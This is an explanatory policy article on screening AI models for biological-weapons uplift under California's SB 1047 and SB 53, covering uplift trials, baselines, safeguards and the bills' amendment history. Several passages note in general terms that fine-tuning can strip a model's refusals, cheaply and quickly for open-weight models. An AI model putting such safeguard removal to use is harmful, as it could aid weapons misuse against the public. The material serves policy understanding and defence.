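# Biological-threat screening of AI models under California's SB 1047 and SB 53

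## What it means to screen an AI model for biological threats

Screening an AI model for biological threats means finding out whether the model could help someone make or release a biological weapon, and limiting that help if it could. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions on almost any subject, including biology. California's legislature has passed two bills on the most powerful of these models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a milder successor, SB 53, a year later. In September 2026 he also signed AB 1864, which regulates companies that sell synthetic DNA and does not cover AI models.

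SB 1047 and SB 53 both concern very large harms from very large AI models, and each lists chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons among the possible causes. Neither bill has a clause called "biological screening". A developer's duties on biology follow from the list of causes, and the same duties cover cyberattacks and models that act without human oversight.

### Three activities with one name

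Model testing, filtering and synthesis screening are all called screening, so it is easy to think a law requires more than it does.

Model testing measures what a model can do. The developer or an outside laboratory asks it virology questions, has specialists probe it, or observes beginners working with its help. The result is a judgement of the model as a whole.

Filtering software checks individual conversations, reading both the user's question and the answer the model is about to give, and blocks the exchange if it appears to concern weapons. Developers often use test results to decide how much filtering a model gets. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several major developers added stronger safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that those models would help novices develop weapons.

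Synthesis screening applies to orders for DNA and involves no AI model. A laboratory can send a DNA sequence to a company as text and receive the physical molecule by post. The company can check whether the sequence belongs to something dangerous and whether the customer is who they claim to be. These checks can catch someone who got past a chatbot's filters, as well as someone who never used a chatbot.

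SB 1047 would have covered both testing and filtering. The bill's text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required a developer to assess before release whether its model could cause or materially enable mass harm, keep the test results, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. Filters are one such safeguard, though the bill did not specifically require them. According to the sponsors' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, developers would have done the assessing themselves, without waiting for any agency's approval.

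SB 53 covers the same two activities through disclosure. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a document explaining how they assess and respond to dangerous capabilities, to follow it, and to summarise the assessments when they release a new model. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, describes the change from SB 1047 as a move from strict safety requirements to greater transparency. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 noted that the bill set no particular standards for the developers' plans.

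AB 1864 covers only synthesis screening. Its text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), sets requirements for sellers of synthetic DNA and makers of the benchtop machines that produce it. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarizes the sellers' duty as verifying their customers' identities and checking the genetic material they ship.

### Uplift and its baseline

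The legal concern is biological uplift, the added ability to cause biological harm that a person gains from an AI model compared with what they could do without it. A chatbot that can explain how viruses replicate is no more alarming than a textbook that does the same. In most studies, the baseline for comparison is what a person could do with the internet, books and ordinary software.

Measuring a chatbot's uplift requires a comparison group. Suppose 100 beginners attempt a laboratory task with a chatbot's help and 60 succeed. If 58 out of another 100 succeed with only a search engine, the chatbot has added very little. If only 10 do, the chatbot has made success six times as likely.

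Real trials have the same form. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a series of tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with access to language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those with the internet alone. The uplift was 13.5 percentage points, or a ratio of about 1.25, and fell just short of statistical significance.

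The same increase can look large as a ratio and small in percentage points. If the success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 people to 3 in 1,000, it triples, but only two more people per thousand succeed. Those two would hardly matter in a student exercise, but they might be the main concern with a weapon that could kill thousands. A figure for uplift therefore means little without the baseline rate.

Researchers who study openly released models have a wider version of the same idea. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call it marginal risk: the risk a model adds beyond what existing technologies, such as web search, or more restricted models already create. They break the assessment into six steps:

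1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without the model.
3. Establish what defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk on top of this.
5. Ask how easily new defenses could meet the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven published studies of misuse, including one on biosecurity, and judged six of the analyses incomplete. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot establish a marginal risk by itself. Their judgment of the evidence dates from early 2024 and concerns far weaker models than today's, so it is more dated than the steps themselves.

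Choosing a baseline is hard because the ordinary internet now includes AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had to keep their internet-only group away from the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. Their control group represents a world without chatbots, which is the right comparison for the effect of AI as a whole but a poor one for the effect of releasing one more model when many already exist. Compared with a world that already has those models, each new one adds little, and every developer can point to the others to argue that its own release makes little difference.

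California's drafters also had to choose a baseline. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, an early draft of SB 1047 covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model. The final texts of SB 1047 and SB 53 instead exclude information that the public can already get from other sources, though SB 53 does not count another general-purpose AI model as one of those sources.

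### Who gains, and from what kind of help

Uplift also depends on the user's expertise. A novice knows little at the start and can gain a lot from patient explanation. A trained virologist already knows most of what a chatbot would explain, and gains mainly if the model saves time or suggests something the virologist would not have thought of. Uplift to novices increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, while helping experts could make the worst attack more severe. A trial with undergraduates measures uplift to novices but provides almost no evidence about uplift to experts.

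Most public evidence concerns novices. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without access. The assisted novices also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its aims both keeping weapons-relevant capabilities out of novices' hands and preventing models from meaningfully advancing weapons development.

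The kind of help a model gives also matters. It can give advice, such as explaining a method or suggesting why an experiment failed, or it can design sequences, which means producing the string of letters that specifies a piece of DNA or a protein. A model that is good at one is not necessarily good at the other. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, general-purpose models from mid-2025 gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong sequences and reagents for a task that required specific DNA fragments. Biological design tools, by contrast, are specialised models that developers train on DNA, RNA or protein data to predict or design sequences. Most biological AI tools are free to download, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and few are close to the size at which the California bills begin to apply.

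### Why information is not a weapon

A person who knows how to make a biological weapon still needs equipment and materials, some of which the law restricts. They also need laboratory skill, much of which is what biologists call tacit knowledge, learned by hand and hard to put into words. Releasing the agent in a way that harms people is a separate technical problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some experts think these barriers still stop most novices, but it describes the overall effect of AI on the risk as substantially uncertain.

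The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some sense of the skill barrier on its own. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of reagents, so they did not have to acquire them, and attempted harmless tasks that model the steps of building a virus. Only 5.2% of the group with language models and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core sequence.

A model raises the risk only to the extent that missing knowledge was holding the person back, so a high score on a biology exam is weak evidence of danger. Kapoor and colleagues suggested in a footnote that access to information might not be a major barrier and that stronger interventions might lie further downstream. Synthesis screening is one such intervention, since it acts on materials.

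However, information can replace some skill. A beginner whose cells keep dying would once have needed an experienced colleague to look at the dish. In the same trial, 60% of the participants with language models uploaded images for the models to analyze. A model that troubleshoots well can replace part of what a supervisor teaches, so it can lower the skill barrier even though the user still does the lab work.

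### The technical terms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model. Both bills set their threshold at 10^26 operations. SB 1047 separately defined a large computing cluster as one capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running continuously at that speed, a cluster would reach the threshold in just under twelve days. Real training runs take longer because hardware never performs at its theoretical maximum. According to a California Legislature analysis of SB 53, companies above the threshold spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train their most advanced models. A developer can calculate compute in advance, but it is only a proxy for a model's ability and doesn't measure biological ability in particular.

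Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It can teach a general model a specialty, and it can also remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning toward the 10^26 threshold.

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and alter. Researchers value such models because they can study and adapt them freely. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer cannot take back copies people have already downloaded and by default does not see how they are used. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Filters on a company's own servers don't apply to copies on other people's computers, so screening these models depends mostly on tests before release.

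A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do or help a person do, before or after release. The cheapest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Trials with human participants cost far more but come closer to measuring uplift. Evaluators must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Hong and colleagues used models without their safety classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests, so they measured what the models could contribute without that safeguard.

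Safeguards are measures to keep a capable model from being misused, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering questions and answers, and checking who the user is. A developer can thus report that a model has dangerous capabilities but is acceptable in practice because of its safeguards. Whether it is acceptable then depends entirely on how well those safeguards work.

### Timeline

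- 7 February 2024: Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047, as Bustamante (2024) records in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*.
- 28 and 29 August 2024: The Assembly passes the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Tech Policy Press tracker. Wiener had amended it heavily two weeks earlier.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.
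- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, the date given in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).
- 9 September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside auditors of AI systems. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must set up a registry of auditors by 1 January 2029.
- 30 September 2026: Newsom signs AB 1864.

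## SB 1047: what the 2024 bill would have required of developers

California's legislators amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, according to the version history in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The biological clause hardly changed. From April onward it referred to the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties", and the final text still did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass". The amendments changed how sure a developer had to be that its model could not contribute to such an attack, and what the state could do if the developer was wrong.

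### The April draft

The central term in the 8 April draft was "hazardous capability". Under the California Legislature's definition, a model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to cause a listed harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" if no covered model were available. The list covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crimes causing at least $500 million in damage, and other threats of comparable severity.

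SB 1047 would have set the baseline for biological uplift as a world with no covered models, so a developer could not have excused its own model by pointing to a rival's equally capable one.

The April definition also counted abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to bring them out. Experts could have trained away the model's refusals and given it specialist data or tools, and anything it could then do would have counted as its capability under the bill. A test of the finished product, by contrast, partly measures how well the model refuses.

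Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and later modification. Since the model did not exist yet, the draft let the developer compare it with either a smaller model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities" or a model that already had a determination. The new model had to score lower than that model on every relevant benchmark and be no more capable in general. A company training the most capable model in the world could hardly meet this test. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

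The determination would have exempted a developer from the bill's duties, but a developer could have trained and released a model without it. Before training, a developer that could not make the determination would have had to secure the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down, and write a testing protocol. After training, it would have run the tests and tried again to make the determination. If it still could not, it could have released the model if it put reasonable safeguards in place and no "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm remained.

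Under the draft, a determination also lost its protection if the developer had ignored foreseeable risks. A risk counted as foreseeable once any developer of a comparable model had identified it. If one company had found that its model could troubleshoot virology experiments, that risk would have been foreseeable for every company with a similar model.

### What "proving a negative" meant for biology

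On 16 April the California Legislature renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption" and changed "shall" to "may", so that developers could skip the pre-training decision and accept the duties. The standard of proof stayed the same, so a developer that wanted the exemption still had to rule out a hazardous capability, which critics complained amounted to proving a negative.

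The complaint had some force in biology. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a poor result may only mean that the evaluators prompted the model badly or gave up early. No one can run the test that would settle the matter, which is to see whether beginners can build a weapon with the model's help. Evaluators use harmless stand-ins, and someone then has to judge how far the results apply to real weapons.

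Small trials are also poor at detecting rare successes. The trial by Hong and colleagues had about 75 people in each group. If none of 75 assisted beginners completes a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 4 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is far too high to rule out the danger of a weapon. Under the April wording, the developer also had to exclude near misses and allow for modifications that nobody had tried yet.

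On 5 June the California Legislature lowered the standard for developers to "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked a hazardous capability and would not come close to one. A new definition said this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that opponents kept describing the bill as a demand for proof about every possible use.

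The June draft also narrowed the range of models covered. The April text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The June text dropped the performance test and added a minimum computing cost of $100 million. This change would have removed the duties of a developer that used efficient methods to produce the same biological ability with less compute.

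### The Assembly committee's rewrite

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), proposed abolishing the exemption. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, an opponent of the bill, which called the exemption a catch-22 because a developer had to train a model to learn whether it was dangerous, but could not train it without already knowing. The Chamber overstated its case, because the bill allowed developers to train models without an exemption if they took precautions. But the Chamber was right that it was strange to have developers certify a judgment about the dangers of a model that did not yet exist.

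The committee removed the only exemption from the bill's duties, partly because of an objection from the bill's opponents. It also reasoned that exempting some models made little sense when the bill assumed that every model above the compute threshold was risky. Under the committee's version, every developer of a covered model would have had to write a protocol and assess its model.

The committee also replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" and changed the baseline for biological threats. The old definition compared how difficult a harm would be to cause with and without the model. The committee noted that a robot that stabbed people might therefore fall outside the bill, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The bill's author and sponsors said they had only meant to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee replaced the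 comparison with an exclusion for information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

The new text also prohibited developers outright from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The April draft had required them to "refrain from" doing so. The committee, citing a dictionary definition, observed that this wording arguably required a company only to try its best.

The revised bill dropped the clause on expert fine-tuning from the definition of the harm and moved its substance to the testing rules, which would have required developers to account for later modifications to a model.

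### Anthropic's letters and the August amendments

The Assembly Judiciary Committee passed the bill 9 to 1 on 2 July, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The July version still required "reasonable assurance" and required developers to send their protocols to the Frontier Model Division, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024).

On 23 July Anthropic (2024), the company that makes Claude, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It said it could not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made a long list of changes. Anthropic gave bioweapons production as an example of catastrophic misuse. It said that most current systems could not yet contribute to such harm, but that there was a "strong likelihood" they soon would.

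Anthropic objected to the state enforcing testing standards before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew which practices worked. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months drafting the company's voluntary safety policy, but the first product launch under the policy still revealed many ambiguities. It worried that a state agency with no experience building such models might write the wrong practices into law.

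Anthropic proposed that SB 1047 rely on deterrence instead. Companies would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it, and the state would mainly enforce honesty about it. If a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic argued that no court would blame a laptop maker for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the maker cannot prevent it. AI developers can train a model not to help, so in Anthropic's view they have a duty to try.

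Liability is a weaker deterrent for biological attacks than for most harms, because damages after a pandemic could far exceed what any company could pay and investigators would have to trace the attack to a particular model. However, a fixed testing rule written in 2024 would have become outdated quickly, and the companies knew more about their models than the state did.

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August by 11 votes to 3, with amendments that met many of Anthropic's requests.

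| Anthropic's request in July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|
| Act before harm only against missing protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties on developers require harm or imminent risk, but injunctions remain available for any violation |
| Let companies decide what the protocol contains | The bill lists what the protocol must cover and leaves the methods to the company |
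| Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, with some powers moved to the Government Operations Agency |
| Remove references to perjury | Accepted |
| Ask for less precision and reproducibility in test plans | Replicable detail required for tests before release, no longer for plans made before training |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus a minimum amount of compute |
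| Delete the catch-all category of critical harm | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Rejected; 72 hours kept |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Rejected |

Other groups had pressed for changes too. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin writes that the new fine-tuning rule was meant to protect open-source developers and that the Frontier Model Division was removed because of worries about institutional overhead. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill.

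For biological testing, the largest change was from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The first standard depended on how confident the developer could be that the model was safe, while the second depended on whether the developer had tested and protected the model as a reasonable person would have. A company could take reasonable care and still miss a dangerous ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that nobody would have to "prove" anything under the new standard. Brookings judged that the change probably meant less rigorous safety but more legal certainty, since courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

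The enrolled bill would have required courts to consider the quality of the protocol, whether the company followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risk. Under the comparison with other developers, one company's thorough biological testing would have made a rival's thin testing look careless, but thin testing would have looked normal if the whole industry tested poorly.

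Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, this time to Newsom. It described the amended bill as halfway between the original and its own proposal, and concluded that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic thought serious misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity might be possible within one to three years. Its remaining worries included the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm occurred, and the unclear relationship between the new auditors and the agency that would regulate them. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* quotes Wiener saying the amendments did not reflect "100% of the changes requested by Anthropic".

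In August 2024, Anthropic called the compliance burden of the amended SB 1047 feasible. It was more critical of the bill when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, complaining of SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates".

### The duties in the final text

The bill that the California Legislature sent to Newsom placed these duties on the developer of a covered model, roughly in the order in which it would have met them:

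1. **Written protocol.** Before training, the developer writes a safety and security protocol describing protections that would amount to reasonable care. The protocol must be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company followed it. The company publishes a redacted copy and shows the Attorney General the full one on request.
2. **Test procedure.** The protocol identifies a procedure for evaluating whether the model or its copies pose an unreasonable risk of a critical harm. It explains how the procedure deals with later changes, including fine-tuning, new tools and the removal of safeguards.
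3. **Assessment before release.** The developer assesses whether the finished model is "reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm".
4. **Test records.** It keeps its tests and results, in enough detail for others to replicate them, for as long as the model is available and five years more.
5. **Safeguards.** It takes reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and to ensure that investigators can trace the model's actions back to the model.
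6. **Ban on release.** It may not release the model if an unreasonable risk of a critical harm remains.
7. **Yearly audit.** From 1 January 2026, it hires an outside auditor each year to check its compliance, and publishes a redacted report.
8. **Incident reports.** It tells the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights, that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm.

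The duties to assess the model and the ban on unreasonable risk would have covered both public release and the company's own use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. For example, a company would have had to assess a powerful model before using it in-house to design drugs.

The bill specified no biological test or passing score. A developer could have used benchmarks, expert probing or trials with beginners, so long as the choice was reasonable. It could also have counted its safeguards, because the test procedure had to take them into account "as appropriate". The April definition had instead focused on what the model could do after experts had tried their best to elicit its abilities. The final text required a company to consider both the model with its safeguards and what might happen if someone removed them, but let the company decide how much weight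 to give each.

The state would have learned of the results mainly through a statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior and due within 30 days of release and every year afterward. The statement would have had to report the outcome of the assessment, the "nature and magnitude" of the harms the model might enable, and an estimate of the risk that the company's protocol would be insufficient.

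The final bill's audit requirement was weaker than the one the Assembly committee had proposed in June. Starting in 2028, the committee's version would have barred developers from releasing a model unless an accredited auditor had issued a certificate. The final text required only a yearly report. Anthropic read it as requiring companies to undergo the audit but not to adopt the auditor's recommendations.

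### Information that anyone could find

The enrolled text excluded harms that a model enabled by giving out information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. The exclusion in the June version required only that the information be "publicly accessible". It would have covered a great deal of biology, because researchers publish their methods and a trained virologist with access to a university library can find most of them.

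Calvin explained the new words with a biological example. If a model combined obscure virology papers into a usable plan for a weapon, the resulting attack would count as a critical harm even if every paper was public, because combining them takes expertise that an ordinary person lacks. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the final bill, describes the exclusion as limiting the bill to marginal risks and leaving out weapon recipes that are easy to find with a search engine.

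SB 1047's exclusion for publicly available information probably would not have covered practical help, such as a model identifying a beginner's mistake from a photograph of a failed cell culture. Textbooks contain general advice on cell culture, but no public source explains what went wrong in that particular dish. A developer could still have argued that the underlying information was public.

The exclusion was also weak because it disregarded information available only from other covered models, while smaller models still counted as public sources. If an open-weight model just below the threshold gave the same answers as a covered model, those answers would have been publicly accessible, at least to people able to run it. The baseline would therefore have risen as small models improved. The Assembly committee had also worried about people posting an advanced model's output online, and the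 final wording does not clearly settle that case.

The word "materially" preserved part of the April comparison. The June text covered harms that a model "caused or enabled", and the enrolled text covered those it "caused or materially enabled". The bill did not define the word. According to the section-by-section summary, judges were expected to ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm without the developer's actions. This is close to the April draft's test of difficulty, except that a court would apply it after an attack.

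### Altered copies and open weights

An attacker might use a copy of a model that someone else had altered, and the bill's rules on such copies changed repeatedly. The April draft made the original developer responsible for preventing misuse of any copy, however much another person had retrained it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also noticed an unintended loophole in the draft. Because most duties applied only to models that were not copies, a company could have trained a model, copied it onto other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt.

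The drafters then tried to define how much retraining makes a new model. The draft of 5 June set the threshold at 25 percent of the original compute. The committee's version set it at 3×10^25 operations, though the committee doubted that a developer could guarantee safety below such a high threshold. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI said that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one part in 65 million of the original training. Retraining far below the threshold could therefore change a model's behavior, though that is not the same as giving it a new weapons capability.

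The final text added a cost of $10 million to the test. Its effect is easiest to see with a fixed price. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then:

- A company that spends more than $30 million on fine-tuning, and so passes 3×10^25 operations, has made a new covered model and takes on the developer's duties.
- If it spends between $10 million and $30 million, its version is a "covered model derivative", and the original developer remains responsible.
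- If it spends less than $10 million, it has no duties as a developer.

Read literally, the enrolled bill counted a fine-tuned copy of a model as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy retrained for a few hundred dollars to answer weapons questions would have been neither a new model nor a derivative, even though the cheapest alterations matter most for misuse. This gap was probably a drafting error, since the June version did not have it and the section-by-section summary describes derivatives simply as copies or modified versions.

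The gap would have mattered less than it appears to, because the developer's test procedure would still have had to cover later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning, however much it cost, and the removal of safeguards. A court could also have found that the original model materially enabled the harm. But the gap would still have given defendants an argument the sponsors had not intended to give them.

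Open-weight developers feared the shutdown requirement more than the testing rules, since nobody can switch off copies on other people's computers. The committee's June text limited the requirement to copies "controlled by the developer" but didn't apply that limit to the original model until the August amendments. The amended bill would have let a company publish its weights even though it couldn't recall them.

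A developer would still have had to judge whether publishing a model posed an unreasonable risk. Brookings thought a jury might find it careless to release a dangerous model without restriction, because people had stripped the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. According to Calvin, this responsibility had a limit, since the original developer would not have materially enabled the harm if an attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

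### The seat for a weapons expert

The August amendments enlarged the Board of Frontier Models, a supervisory body, from five members in the committee's June version to nine. They added a seat for an expert in CBRN weapons, whom the governor would appoint and the Senate confirm. The last amendments, on 22 August, appear to have changed only the board's composition, according to LexBlog.

Each year from 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have produced compute thresholds, binding rules for auditors, and guidance on preventing critical harms, all subject to the board's approval. The board would not have examined any company's biological tests. Developers would have had to consider the guidance but would not have been bound by it. The expert, with one vote in nine, might therefore have influenced what counted as a reasonable biological test. The bill did not guarantee that the expert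 would know biology, since a nuclear weapons specialist also qualified.

### Penalties

Under the April version of the bill, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones, without showing that the violation had harmed anyone. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that a court could also have ordered the company to delete the model and its weights in response to harm or an imminent threat.

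The final bill kept the percentages and reduced their reach. The June draft had already changed the base to the cost of the training compute at average cloud prices, and the maximum penalty under the enrolled text can be written as:

- first violation: 0.10 × cost of training compute
- any later violation: 0.30 × cost of training compute

These penalties would have applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026 that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Auditors and cloud companies would have faced separate fines, with maximums starting at $50,000.

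The enrolled text allowed the Attorney General to sue over any violation and restricted only the penalties, although Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened. Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) gives the example of a court ordering a developer to reduce an unreasonable risk before it continues to sell the model. Such an injunction could have forced a company to carry out a biological test it had skipped, with no consequence beyond the delay and the cost of the test and legal fees.

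It is unclear whether the lack of a test could itself have been an "imminent risk." A company might have created such a risk by releasing a model it knew to be useful for weapons, with no safeguards, but one that had never tested its model would have been harder to penalize, because the state would first have had to show that the model was dangerous.

### One model under two texts

Suppose a company trains a model using 1.5×10^26 operations and $150 million of compute. It asks 200 beginners to plan a harmless laboratory project that resembles one stage of weapons work. Half use the model with its safeguards off, and the other half have only the internet. Specialists judge 30 of the 100 assisted plans workable, and 10 of the 100 unassisted ones.

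Under the text of 8 April, the company could not have claimed before training that the model would be harmless, because it expected the model to outperform anything already cleared. After training, the trial results would have prevented a positive safety determination. The company had to rule out even the possibility that the model, after expert fine-tuning and with a margin for safety, could come close to being able to help cause mass casualties. It could not have done so after a threefold increase on a stand-in task, although that increase does not establish that the model has this ability. If the company had certified the model as safe while knowing otherwise, its officers would have risked prosecution for perjury.

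A developer whose model had a hazardous capability could still have released it with reasonable safeguards, so long as no unreasonable risk remained, but would have had to report the capability to the Frontier Model Division every year. If the model had cost $200 million to develop, excluding labor, a first violation could have cost the developer up to $20 million, whether or not anyone was harmed.

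Under the enrolled text, the company would have had to decide whether the model was reasonably capable of materially enabling a critical harm. The trial is directly relevant to the exclusion for public information, because the unassisted group were ordinary people with access to public sources. The 20 extra workable plans are evidence that the model supplied something those people could not readily find. The company might reply that making a plan is much easier than making a weapon. A careful developer would probably have treated the result as a warning and added safeguards.

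Suppose the developer adds filters and repeats the trial, and only 12 of the 100 assisted plans are workable. It could then have defended offering the model through its own servers fairly easily, especially if competitors did the same with similar models. Publishing the weights would have been much harder to defend, because the filters would not go with them and the test procedure had to account for what users could do after removing the model's refusals. The relevant figure for that release would have been closer to 30 than to 12.

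If the company had skipped the trial and no harm had followed, it would have faced a possible injunction and most likely no penalty. If someone had used the model in an attack, the maximum penalty would have been $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. The company could also have owed damages, which the bill did not cap and which could have been far larger.

Under the enrolled text, a covered model had to exceed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, so a competitor that trained an equally capable model for $95 million would have had no duty to test it. The April draft had no cost threshold. It would have covered the competitor's model if training took more than 10^26 operations or if the model was likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute.

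## The 2024 dispute over feasibility and the governor's veto

In August 2024, while legislators were amending SB 1047, its supporters and opponents argued over whether the state should require tests for biological risk. The biologist who presented that risk to lawmakers did not think the models available that summer could help anyone start a pandemic. The two sides disagreed about whether to act before models gained that ability, and whether the available tests would reveal much.

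### Esvelt's demonstration

On 14 August 2024, the day before the bill's hearing in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Kevin Esvelt took part in a demonstration for lawmakers in Sacramento. Esvelt is an associate professor at the MIT Media Lab and a co-founder of the biosecurity organization SecureBio. According to Courthouse News' *California AI regulation bill heads to must-pass hearing*, he said that current models still made mistakes that would send an attacker down the wrong path, but that at the current rate of progress they might become dangerous in two to five years.

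Esvelt called the risk small, "but small does not mean zero." He was mainly worried about contagious viruses. An attacker has to spread a traditional biological weapon over a city, but someone trying to cause a pandemic needs to infect only a handful of people. If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 10,000 a year and the pandemic would kill 10 million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify a fair amount of testing. But nobody had a good estimate of the probability of an attack. Esvelt acknowledged that not everyone in his field shared his fear, though he said many found it plausible.

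Ari Kagan, an adviser to one of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security California Action, argued that the uncertainty supported the bill, because if nobody knows whether a model can help someone make a virus, developers should test it. This is a good argument if testing is cheap compared with the possible harm and the result could change what the developer does. But if the tests can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one, developers would pay for them without anyone learning much.

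### Whether adequate tests existed

Representative Zoe Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House science committee, attacked the bill in a letter to Wiener on 7 August, arguing that developers still lacked the standardized evaluations needed to confirm with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom. Their letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, described the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks as "still in their infancy". On 19 August Lofgren and Anna Eshoo made the same case to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly.

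Wiener (2024) answered the first letter on 11 August, before the other two were written. He pointed out that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had just published a detailed draft on preventing the misuse of large models. The biggest developers had also promised the White House and an international summit in Seoul that they would run safety tests. He wrote that lawmakers who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything.

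Lofgren was right about the state of the tests. Neither the draft on good practice nor the promises to test gave developers a standardized method of evaluation. Wiener conceded that NIST had not issued final guidance. In 2024 developers had not agreed on what score on a biology benchmark, or what result in a trial with beginners, marked a model as dangerous.

But Lofgren overstated the bill's demands when she wrote that it required companies to adhere to guidance that did not exist. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi, writing for the co-sponsor Encode Justice, replied that the bill contained no such requirement. The enrolled text supports Gandhi, since it required developers only to consider the guidance.

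The objection also became somewhat weaker when the August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," because a developer can take reasonable care even with imperfect tests. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) said the amendments added flexibility and clarity but still objected that the science was underdeveloped.

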